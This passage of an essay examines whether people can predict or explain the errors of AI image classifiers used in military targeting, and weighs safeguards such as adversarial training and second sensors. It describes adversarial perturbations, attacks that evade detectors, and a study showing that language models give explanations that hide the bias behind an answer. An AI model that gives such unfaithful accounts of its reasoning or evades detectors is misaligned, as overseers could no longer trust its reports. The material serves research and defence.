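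Zhou and Firestone reasonably point out that the list of possible mistakes may be short in real situations. A military classifier might have only ten categories, all known to its operator. However, military categories also tend to look alike, as the well-chosen alternatives did. An operator may correctly guess that the classifier will confuse a T-72 with another tank and still not know which one.

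### Which images will it get wrong?

People in the Zhou and Firestone experiments knew that the machine's answers were surprising. Operators usually don't know that, and have to work out for themselves when to be suspicious.

*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) tested whether people can anticipate a machine's errors, using unaltered photographs that fool many classifiers, like those in the ImageNet-A collection. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow a "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella a "broom". Participants with no special knowledge accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In three further experiments, people also predicted what the wrong label would be, so they weren't just picking out pictures that looked unusual. In a fifth experiment, people saw the photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to an operator's work, and could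 still anticipate the mistakes.

This is evidence that people can foresee a machine's errors. The straw umbrella shows how they could do so, since anyone can see that it resembles a broom without believing that it is one. But participants had been asked to think about machine mistakes, and the photographs came from collections in which such mistakes are much more common than in ordinary use.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, got the opposite result with photographs from ImageNet-A. They asked people to predict which of two labels a classifier had given a picture. When the classifier was wrong, the two labels were its answer and the correct one, and the researchers did not tell participants that it had made a mistake. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a typical participant would predict the classifier's label correctly for about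 26% of these photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For ordinary pictures that the classifier got right, the estimate was about 97%.

People scored below chance because they kept choosing the true label. They could see what was in the picture and assumed that the classifier would recognize it too. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, describes this as expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. The two studies probably got different results largely because they gave people different tasks. People who look for possible machine mistakes can find some, but people who only predict the machine's answer tend to give their own.

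*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest measurement of belief projection, the habit of expecting a machine to classify things as we would. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". Without help, people predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Someone who recognised every object and always expected the classifier to agree would have scored 100% and 0%, and most people were much closer to that than to predicting both well.

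Familiarity with the categories widened the gap between the errors people predicted and the errors the classifier made. People who can easily tell two categories apart expect the classifier to do so too. If this carries over to military images, an analyst who has studied tanks for 20 years could be worse than a recruit at predicting which ones a classifier will confuse.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the habit with explanations. A program picked training images that would lead a learner to the classifier's answer, and added maps of the pixels that had influenced it most. People then predicted 44% of the mistakes, but their success with correct answers fell from 85% to 79%. This trade looks different for a classifier that is usually right. In their experiment, two-thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong. If people kept the same success rates with a classifier that made only ten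 mistakes in 100 answers, the results would be:

| | Mistakes foreseen, out of 10 | Correct answers wrongly doubted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 13 |
| Explanation | 4 | 19 |

Foreseeing one more mistake would therefore mean about six more false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if the mistake means bombing a bus, but an operator who gets 19 false alarms for every four real ones may start to ignore the alarms. The program also needs the classifier's answer to produce these explanations, so they may help an operator learn what to expect next time, but they can't warn about a picture before the classifier has labelled it.

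The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the US military, tried a simpler aid. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as showing baseball. Each person saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. In the last two blocks, some participants also saw the four most similar pictures, according to the features the classifier used.

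In the final block, after 40 rounds of feedback, people with the similar pictures correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, clearly more than the 12.8 predicted by people without them. But the classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so someone who had learned nothing and always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14, beating the people without the similar pictures and nearly matching those with them.

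The aid also made people less accurate at recognising baseball themselves. People without it were right about 98% of the time, but those with it were right only 92% to 93% of the time in the last two blocks. On one picture their accuracy was 56%, compared with 99% for people without the aid. Learning to see as the classifier does apparently made people share some of its mistakes, which is a serious drawback when their job is to catch them.

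### Would a colleague be easier to predict?

Using your own judgement to predict someone else's is sensible when that person sees as you do. On pictures such as the cat with elephant skin, people's errors overlapped far more with each other's than with a standard classifier's. Your own difficulty with such a picture therefore helps you predict a colleague's errors but hardly helps you predict that classifier's.

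The method has limits with people too. It works only if they notice that a picture is difficult, and people who make a confident mistake haven't noticed. When people search images for a target, many of their misses are close to random, so the same person may miss something on one look and find it on the next. Nobody could predict which pictures those misses will occur on, though a supervisor might predict more of them at the end of a long shift.

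False context causes a different problem because colleagues can share it. Someone outside the room who knew that the white Corolla belonged to an aid worker could have predicted how the watchers in Kabul would misread the water containers. The watchers couldn't predict each other's error because they shared the belief that caused it. Likewise, on the Vincennes, people who had heard the same false report could most easily predict a colleague's judgement, but they were the least likely to recognise it as a mistake.

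People probably foresee human errors better than the alien errors of a plain classifier, but mainly when the errors come from a difficult image. None of these experiments directly tested whether strange errors are harder to foresee, because none asked people to forecast both a colleague's and a classifier's mistakes on the same images. Such a test would give analysts a set of drone images, have them mark those a colleague would mislabel and those the classifier would mislabel, and score both lists.

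### Predicting newer models

For newer language models, task difficulty seems to match human judgments more closely. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on tasks that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. For this kind of work, the experts' ratings were a better warning of errors than the models' confidence.

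That wouldn't help with every failure. Few people would rate counting a puma's legs as difficult, yet leading models got it wrong almost every time when the puma had five. People also still project onto these systems. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants expected generative AI to choose as people in general would and, as a separate effect, as they themselves would.

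People would do better if the machine followed a rule they could grasp. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared algorithms with different objectives, some of which the paper calls "available, compact, and aligned", meaning roughly that people can easily think of them and state them simply. When the objective was of this kind, 61% of participants largely or completely worked it out, compared with less than 1% for the other objectives. Those who had it completely right then predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5% accuracy.

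This suggests that operators could anticipate the errors caused by some shortcuts very well if engineers found those shortcuts first. Anyone who knows that the network in the star-and-moon example classifies by position can predict nearly all its mistakes without knowing anything else about it. A briefing that a classifier relies on soil colour would be similarly easy to use. But no short rule describes how thousands of tiny pixel changes combine to make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

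Other programs can learn patterns in a machine's errors that people can't. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict when three vision-language models would wrongly answer questions about photographs. The models were GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all small commercial models from 2025. The network learned from records of the models' past mistakes. For a new question, it used only the picture and the text to make its prediction, before the target model had answered.

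When the predictor compared a question that a model would fail with one it would get right, it rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also narrow the type of failure, such as miscounting or misreading text, to two of 12 possibilities, which included the correct one 73% to 78% of the time. It worked less well as an alarm because only a quarter of its warnings about GPT-5 Nano were correct, though it caught 67% of that model's failures. It was much better than guessing at choosing which answers to check first, but not nearly accurate enough to decide which ones to trust.

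*Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024) does something similar for plain image classifiers, training a "mentor" network to predict another network's errors. Mentors learned best from pictures with faint adversarial changes, of about one brightness level in 256. These mentors also became better at predicting errors on ordinary and slightly damaged pictures, and what they learned about one classifier carried over to another. A program can therefore sometimes anticipate errors caused by changes that no operator could see, at least when it has trained on similar attacks.

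### An enemy with a copy

An operator who can see the image may be able to anticipate an error when something looks odd. A truck with zebra stripes or a bomber covered in tyres looks strange to anyone, so the operator has reason to doubt the label, even without being able to guess what the wrong label will be. Operators get no such warning from faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see the gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They note that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, in which case training would not help.

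An enemy with a copy of the classifier can test a perturbation on it and see which wrong answer comes out, so the enemy doesn't have to predict the error by intuition. The owner can run the classifier too, but has to anticipate whatever the enemy might show it, while the enemy needs to find only one perturbation that works.

A forecast of how often the classifier will fail also becomes less reliable when an enemy can choose the images. Suppose that one paint pattern in 1,000 makes a truck unrecognisable. A test with randomly chosen patterns would find a failure rate of about 0.1%, and an operator who trusted it would expect few failures. But an enemy who tries 5,000 patterns in private has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then paint it on every truck. The failure rate on those trucks could be close to 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the test was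 accurate for randomly chosen patterns.

An enemy may not need an exact copy of a drone's classifier to predict its errors. Elsayed and colleagues relied on the fact that adversarial examples made with known models can transfer to unknown ones. Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 patterns that several networks confidently labelled in the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. For patterns like these, an enemy with a different, publicly available classifier could predict the drone's answer far better than the drone's operator could.

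Vision-language models share failures too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of visual reasoning tasks for current models, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. An enemy could therefore learn something about a secret military model's failures by studying commercial models, but the military model's owner could do the same.

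The enemy can't predict a classifier's errors perfectly, because even a pattern designed for a known classifier, like the one on the MIT turtle, fails in some views. The owner can also retrain the classifier, making a captured copy out of date. But Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks can carry over between networks trained on similar data, so if the owner retrains on much the same images, the enemy's predictions may remain mostly accurate.

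## Can the cause of an error be explained afterwards?

Unlike the operator, investigators of a wrong strike already know that the label was wrong, and they have weeks to find out why. But "why" can refer to several questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

Suppose a drone has attacked a bus after labelling it "rocket launcher". Investigators may want to know which feature caused the label, perhaps a pattern on the roof. They may want to know the reasons for the decision to attack, meaning the beliefs and aims that made it seem right. Or they may want to find a change that would prevent a repeat, such as new training pictures or a second camera.

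With human errors, one explanation often gives the cause, the person's reason and a remedy. If a gunner fired because headquarters had wrongly warned of rocket launchers on that road, the warning was both the cause of the mistake and the gunner's reason for firing, and better checking of warnings is an obvious remedy. A plain classifier has no beliefs about the bus, so investigators may find the pixels that moved its score and still have no mistaken belief to describe to the victims' families. The people who chose the training data and approved the drone did have reasons, though, and an inquiry can question them.

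Even a complete account of the cause can be nearly useless. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up 10,000 pixels, a faint change lowered a tank's score from +2 to −1. Every pixel contributed equally to that drop, and undoing the change on any 3,334 of them would restore the answer "tank". Investigators could choose from an enormous number of equally good explanations, none of which would mean anything to a person.

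### How machine explanations work

The most common explanation for an image classifier's answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most to that answer. A simple way to make one is to cover one small patch of the picture at a time and run the classifier again. If covering the bus's roof cuts the confidence in "rocket launcher" from 97% to 10%, while covering the wheels leaves it at 96%, the map marks the roof as important.

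A faster method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂(score) / ∂xᵢ|

For the simple tank classifier, this value is 0.01 for every pixel, so the map would be all one colour. Maps of real networks have more structure. A widely used method called Grad-CAM highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

A convincing map, such as one that neatly outlines the bus, might not reflect anything the classifier learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) cites earlier tests in which some methods produced similar maps even after researchers had replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones.

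Example-based explanations use other pictures, often the training images that most influenced the answer. To find them, engineers can calculate how the network's internal numbers would have to change to reduce its error on the test picture, and do the same for each training picture. If g stands for the direction of that change, the comparison is:

influence = (g_train · g_test) / (|g_train| × |g_test|)

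A value near 1 means a little more training on that picture would also improve the answer on the test picture, and a negative value means it would make that answer worse.

Bacha and George combined the two kinds of explanation by marking the important regions inside the training images. When their network labelled a sheep "dog", the most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second image, the harmful region was the dog.

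Bacha and George then trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The network learned to rely on the square, and often labelled sheep without one "cow". A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, because the real cause was the missing square. Tracing the mistake back to the training images revealed this cause. Bacha and George knew what to look for because they had added the square themselves, but an investigator who had the weapon without its training data could easily have missed it.

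### Do explanations help people?

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave online workers photographs with the correct labels and told them that an algorithm had misidentified each one. The workers had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options, four of them random. Some also saw five saliency maps for each photograph.

The maps made people worse at picking the algorithm's label. In the stricter of two experiments, which used 200 photographs and separate groups of workers, people without maps picked it 73% of the time and people with maps 63%. In the other experiment, the figures were 81% without maps and 73% with them.

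Most of the loss came from two types of error. When the classifier had confused objects that look alike, success fell from 84% to 66%. When it had relied on the surroundings, for example by labelling a bathroom scene "shower curtain" with no curtain in view, success fell from 59% to 41%. Only 18 photographs were of the second type, but the result is discouraging because investigators would most want maps to reveal shortcuts like this.

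Folke and colleagues got a more favourable result when they added explanations to their task, in which participants predicted which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Some participants saw a saliency map, some saw four example images chosen to teach them the classifier's answer, and some saw both. The percentages below are again estimates for a typical participant.

| Help given | Natural adversarial photograph, classifier wrong | Ordinary photograph, classifier wrong | Ordinary photograph, classifier right |
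|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

People with maps got 95% of the last column right, where tossing a coin would get only half, so their score of 49% does not mean they were guessing. The maps helped them notice when the classifier's label was likely to differ from their own. Folke and colleagues suggest this is because a map can show the classifier relying on something odd, and they found a larger benefit for natural adversarial photographs than for ordinary mistakes. That difference is less certain, since pilot work for *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) found no clear distinction between the two.

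Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict between these studies. In the Folke experiment, a strange map could stop people from expecting the classifier to agree with them. Shen and Huang's participants didn't need a map for that, because they had all been told that the algorithm was wrong. They needed to know what it had mistaken the object for, and a map shows only which parts of the image influenced its answer.

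*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that saliency maps helped most consistently when people used them to detect that a system relied on a biased cue. The maps didn't help in the three studies that required people to understand why a system misclassified pictures. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that people learned from the maps about some of the features a network used, but got very limited help in predicting its answers to new pictures.

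Unlike these participants, who were mostly laypeople, accident investigators know both the true label and the wrong one, and can test their ideas by changing the picture. In interviews that Müller reviewed, professional AI developers found maps useful for forming and checking such ideas. But they could also stop looking too soon, after a few examples seemed to reveal the problem. Experts investigating a machine's error can therefore suffer from confirmation bias, just like the people who watched the white Corolla.

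### Tracing a single mistake

Newer methods can produce accounts that read much like explanations of human errors. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) traces the mislabelling of a goldfish as "snail" to the stones around it, whose compact shapes and textures resembled a snail more than the small fish did. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) follows a mistake through a network's layers. When a classifier labelled a tiger cat "boxer", the lower half of the picture had activated concepts such as "striped feline", but the upper half had activated "boxer dog", which determined the label.

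The same approach is spreading to vision-language models. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces a wrong answer to influential training examples and the concepts they share with the question and picture. In its example, the model attended to relevant parts of the picture but relied on the wrong concept.

These accounts are plausible, but a map that highlights stones doesn't prove that the stones caused the mistake. To test that, investigators would have to paint the stones out of the image and see whether the answer changed. Researchers also choose which cases to publish, so a few good examples show that a method can produce a sensible account, but not how often its accounts are correct.

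Other methods search for the change that would correct the answer. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gradually alters a handwritten 4 that a classifier had read as a 9. The answer moves strongly towards 4 as the top bends upwards. This suggests that the top of the original was nearly closed, so a person might have misread it too. In another case, a classifier labelled a checked coat "shirt", apparently because many shirts in the collection had checks.

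*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) looks for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels that would make a classifier detect a brain tumour it had missed. As adversarial examples show, faint changes can flip a network's answer on many pictures, so the smallest successful change might work for reasons unrelated to why the network missed the tumour. A bent pen stroke in a handwritten digit is more informative because it is a realistic difference between two digits.

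### A failure to see or a failure to know

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to recognise the object, or it may have recognised the object but lacked the right fact about it. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If a model describes a rocket launcher as a harmless truck, a clearer image might help if the model failed to recognise the launcher, but not if it recognised the launcher and lacked the right fact about it.

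In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to distinguish failures to recognise what a picture shows from failures to know facts about it. They asked four openly available models nearly 7,000 questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. One model placed the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. When the researchers asked whether the picture showed the Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City, so it had failed to recognise the building. Another model correctly identified a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong continent as its home.

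If a model recognised the object but answered wrongly, the researchers repeated the question with the object's name in it. A correct answer this time suggested that the model had stored the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture alone, while another wrong answer suggested that it hadn't stored the fact. To include failures caused by poor images, they also took pictures that a model recognised and damaged them until it no longer did.

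They then trained small programs, called probes, to predict these outcomes from the model's internal activity before it had written a word. The table gives the average score of the best type of probe for each distinction.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Damaged picture or unknown object | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
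| Missing fact or fact not retrieved | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure what share of a probe's alarms are right, across settings that range from raising very few alarms to catching every case. They aren't percentages of correct answers. The score from guessing depends on how common the case is, so 86.7 is a more modest result than it looks.

The 97.0 should also be read with caution, because the researchers had artificially damaged every picture in one group and none in the other. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting blur or noise. It was barely possible to tell a fact the model lacked from one it had but failed to retrieve.

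The predictions were still useful for choosing a remedy. Depending on the predicted failure, GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the object, reworded the question or supplied facts, and the original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most tests, the largest share of the gain came from cases where GPT-5 supplied facts, so the improvement doesn't prove that the diagnoses were right. The researchers describe their labels as practical diagnoses, not true causes. Outside investigators could use such probes only with access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

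### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

Investigators seem to have the best chance of explaining an error when they recover the weapon with its software still readable. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In August, *The New York Times* published an investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

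The published evidence doesn't show that the drone misclassified anything. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it towards a particular gas station, where its software was to choose the final target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It apparently never reached the target it had selected. This suggests an error in flight rather than recognition, although the drone could also have selected the wrong object.

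The choice of a gas station wasn't a recognition error either. Gas stations were among the targets the software was designed to recognise, according to Ukrainian experts cited in BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026). Other accounts mention propane tanks.

Investigators could read the data on the drone's small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, because it wasn't encrypted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. The drones also carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, which is strong evidence that no one was steering them at the end of their flights.

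A list of target types shows a good deal about what the designers wanted, but not which features the network uses to recognise those targets. The network might identify a propane tank by its shape or by the gas station around it. If the trained network survived, investigators could find out which by running it on pictures of propane tanks, water tanks and empty forecourts. No published account describes such a test.

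The code alone cannot show what happened in the last seconds of the flight. Investigators would also need the camera's final images and a record of the scores the software gave each object, and the published finds include neither. They might need the training images too, as the experiment with the red square showed, and those are presumably still in Russia.

Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the computers from two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The evidence about that drone's software comes from one side in the war.

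### Replaying a machine and questioning a person

If investigators do have the original image, the network and all its settings, they can run the decision again. The same inputs will normally produce the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Investigators can then remove the pattern from the bus's roof, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the label changes. They can test thousands of such variations. They can't rerun a gunner's decision, because they can't recreate the same fatigue and fear or erase the gunner's memory of the outcome.

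An inquiry can ask the gunner for an explanation, but a sincere answer may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair 40% of the time and the far-left pair only 12%. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it could have mattered.

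People can explain decisions they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for preferring the face they hadn't chosen.

Testimony can still be useful. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on information they are paying attention to, especially at the time, but are less reliable when asked afterwards to work out what caused their behaviour. So a gunner's account of what headquarters said is better evidence than the gunner's theory of why the bus looked like a launcher. Even memories of what people saw need checking, since the *Vincennes* crew sincerely remembered a falling aircraft that the ship's recordings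 showed climbing. Errors caused by false context also often leave documents, such as the outdated record at Minab, that investigators can examine without relying on memory.

Vision-language models can also give reasons for their answers, but investigators shouldn't assume that those reasons caused the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could become biased towards answer "(A)" after seeing examples in which "(A)" was always correct. The models' explanations justified the biased answers but almost never mentioned the pattern, much like the shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings. Models are easier to test for such a bias than people, because investigators can reorder the options and run the model again.

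Explaining an error afterwards depends on having saved the right data. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6 megabytes, so a 20-minute flight at 30 images a second would produce about 224 gigabytes. A drone could save only the few images it used for its final decision, but they may be lost if it explodes on its target without sending them.

Compressed video takes much less space, but compression discards fine detail and can remove the perturbation that caused the error. When investigators run the recording through the same classifier, it might then correctly output "bus", and they would be unable to reproduce the error.

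## Which safeguards work against each kind of error?

An army can sometimes prevent harm from an error it could not predict or explain. Engineers can make the classifier harder to fool, and a person or a second sensor can catch a wrong label before anyone fires. But an army needs both a defence against misleading pixels and a way to check for false warnings, because neither safeguard prevents the other kind of error.

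### Training on attacks

The most widely studied defence against faint perturbations is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the classifier while they train it. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that makes the network's answer worst. The engineers then adjust the network so that it answers correctly despite that change. In symbols, they look for the network settings θ that solve

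minimise over θ: average over images of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here L measures the network's error on an image x with correct label y, and δ is any change to the image within a fixed limit, often eight of 256 brightness levels per pixel. The search usually takes ten steps per image, so training takes about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

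*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained in this way with ordinary ones. For each of three collections of photographs, the table shows the best ordinary classifier and the classifier that best resisted a standard set of four attacks.

| Collection | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images | Most resistant classifier, unaltered images | Most resistant classifier, under attack |
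|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The attacks on ImageNet could change each pixel only half as much, so its last figure isn't comparable with the other two. The newest resistant classifier in the comparison dates from 2024, and someone may have built a better one since. The table also overstates how much the training itself reduces accuracy, because the ordinary classifiers often have better designs. On ImageNet, resistant classifiers were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design.

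Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an army must choose between the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong, as such classifiers often do. If the enemy alters a share q of the images, the two are equally accurate when

99.5 × (1 − q) = 93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.3 × q

which gives a q of about 7%. Below that, the resistant classifier makes more mistakes overall. The same sum gives 16% for ImageNet and 32% for CIFAR-100. An army might still prefer the resistant classifier below those levels, since an enemy would choose the mistakes that hurt most. But no published account confirms that anyone has used such perturbations in battle, while the extra mistakes on ordinary images would start on the first day.

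This training covers only the kinds of change that engineers include in it. Zebra stripes on a truck change many pixels by far more than eight levels, and new terrain changes almost every pixel.

Ordinary training on more images makes classifiers harder to fool, but only slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested 36 vision models trained on collections of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests covered random changes, masks, altered objects and unusual styles, none of which required access to the model's inner workings. Each tenfold increase in data cut the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2% on average. If that trend held across the whole range, the 18,000-fold increase from the smallest collection to the largest would cut the success rate by only 13% or 14%.

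### The mistakes that remain

Some of the images that still fool classifiers after adversarial training also fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 altered images. The team counted an image as still showing the original object if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 1,902 images still showed the original object and 727 did not.

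In 39% of those 727, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like a different animal or vehicle. The pictures in the rest were too unclear to recognise. So roughly 72% of the surviving mistakes were still alien, 11% were clearly humanlike, and 17% involved unrecognisable pictures.

If people had recognised every image the classifier got right, they would have averaged about 90% on the whole set, compared with 74% for the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues also projected that classifiers trained with current methods would level off near 90%. Reaching the human score would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

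The human figure is uncertain because it comes from three people, all researchers on the project, and the pictures are only 32 pixels on each side, which makes some of the originals hard to recognise. The attack was also designed to fool the classifier, so people might do worse against changes designed to fool them. Still, the result matters for anyone who plans to have a person check the classifier's output, because robust training first removes the mistakes a person would have caught. The mistakes that remain are more likely to get past the person too.

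### Are humanlike models harder to fool?

Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made for resistant networks disrupt people far more than those made for ordinary networks, which suggests that resistant networks use more of what people use. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far the resemblance goes. They started from random static and altered it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They did this many times and worked out in how many independent directions the resulting "cats" varied:

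number of directions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the answer is three.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category vary in about 10 directions by this measure, but the images that an ordinary network assigned to one category varied in about 3,060. The images a network labels "cat" therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible images, and a picture of a truck is never far from one of them. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions when the network resisted attacks better. Even for the most resistant networks, they varied in about 250, though a few had begun to look like real horses, dogs and deer.

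The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and networks, because people would accept far more images as cats than the photographs in the collection, including drawings and noisy pictures. But the ordinary networks and CLIP also accepted plain static, which no person would. The images CLIP matched to a string of gibberish letters varied in about as many directions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

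Choosing a more humanlike classifier does not guarantee safety. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, published in January 2026, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 tests. Some tests measured how closely a model's internal activity matched recordings from primate brains, and others measured how closely its behaviour matched people's, including by error consistency. They then attacked the models with faint changes of at most one brightness level.

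Models' average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the differences in their resistance to the weakest attack, and almost none for the other attacks. Similarity to brain recordings explained 9% at most. Some individual tests explained much more. Models were harder to fool if they responded to texture more as brains do, and easier to fool if they could recognise objects whose overall shape had been broken up. With 105 tests, about five would look significant by luck, so these results are leads to follow up. Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models with a built-in imitation of the brain's early visual processing because the attack couldn't run properly on them. The same problem may have gone unnoticed in earlier reports that such models are robust.

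### Unusual inputs and second sensors

Engineers can leave the classifier as it is and add a detector that warns when an image differs from the training data. One common design compares the network's internal numbers for the new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart. Such detectors suit accidental changes, such as an unfamiliar sensor or snow on the ground, better than deliberate attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors of adversarial examples and got past all of them by designing attacks that fooled the classifier and the detector together.

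False alarms are a problem even without an opponent. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images are unusual, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the normal ones. It will raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. An operator who finds that most alarms are false may stop checking them carefully.

Simple checks on operating conditions can be more useful. Shaya's radar classifier became much less accurate as the viewing angle moved away from the training angles. Because a radar already records its viewing angle, a program could withhold a label when that angle is more than, say, 15 degrees from any in the training data. Such a rule might have helped the overconfident Air Force program described earlier.

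A second sensor can catch mistakes that the first can't detect, but the army has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each mistake 5% of buses for launchers and miss 10% of real launchers, independently of each other.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Buses reported | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One camera alone | 5% | 10% |
| Both cameras must report it | 0.25% | 19% |
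| Either camera may report it | 9.75% | 1% |

Requiring the cameras to agree protects the bus but misses more launchers. The figures also depend on the cameras failing independently. A faint printed pattern on the roof probably wouldn't affect the thermal camera, so this safeguard is strong against that kind of alien error, but it is weak against Russia's newer decoys, which imitate heat and radio signals so that the sensors will agree.

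### Why different mistakes help

A person can serve as the second sensor, and it helps that machine errors are unlike human ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and several neural networks label 4,800 images, many of them noisy, for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined two answers at a time, giving more weight to the more confident one.

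Pairs of one person and one network did well compared with two people or two networks, especially on very noisy images, because their judgements overlapped less. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

The theory behind the result shows how much this matters. For two equally good observers whose judgements have a correlation ρ, combining their answers makes the correct label stand out from the noise more clearly by a factor of

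√(2 / (1 + ρ))

A second person whose judgments have a correlation of 0.7 with the first person's adds only 8%, while a network with a correlation of 0.4 adds 20%. If the two always judged alike, the second would add nothing.

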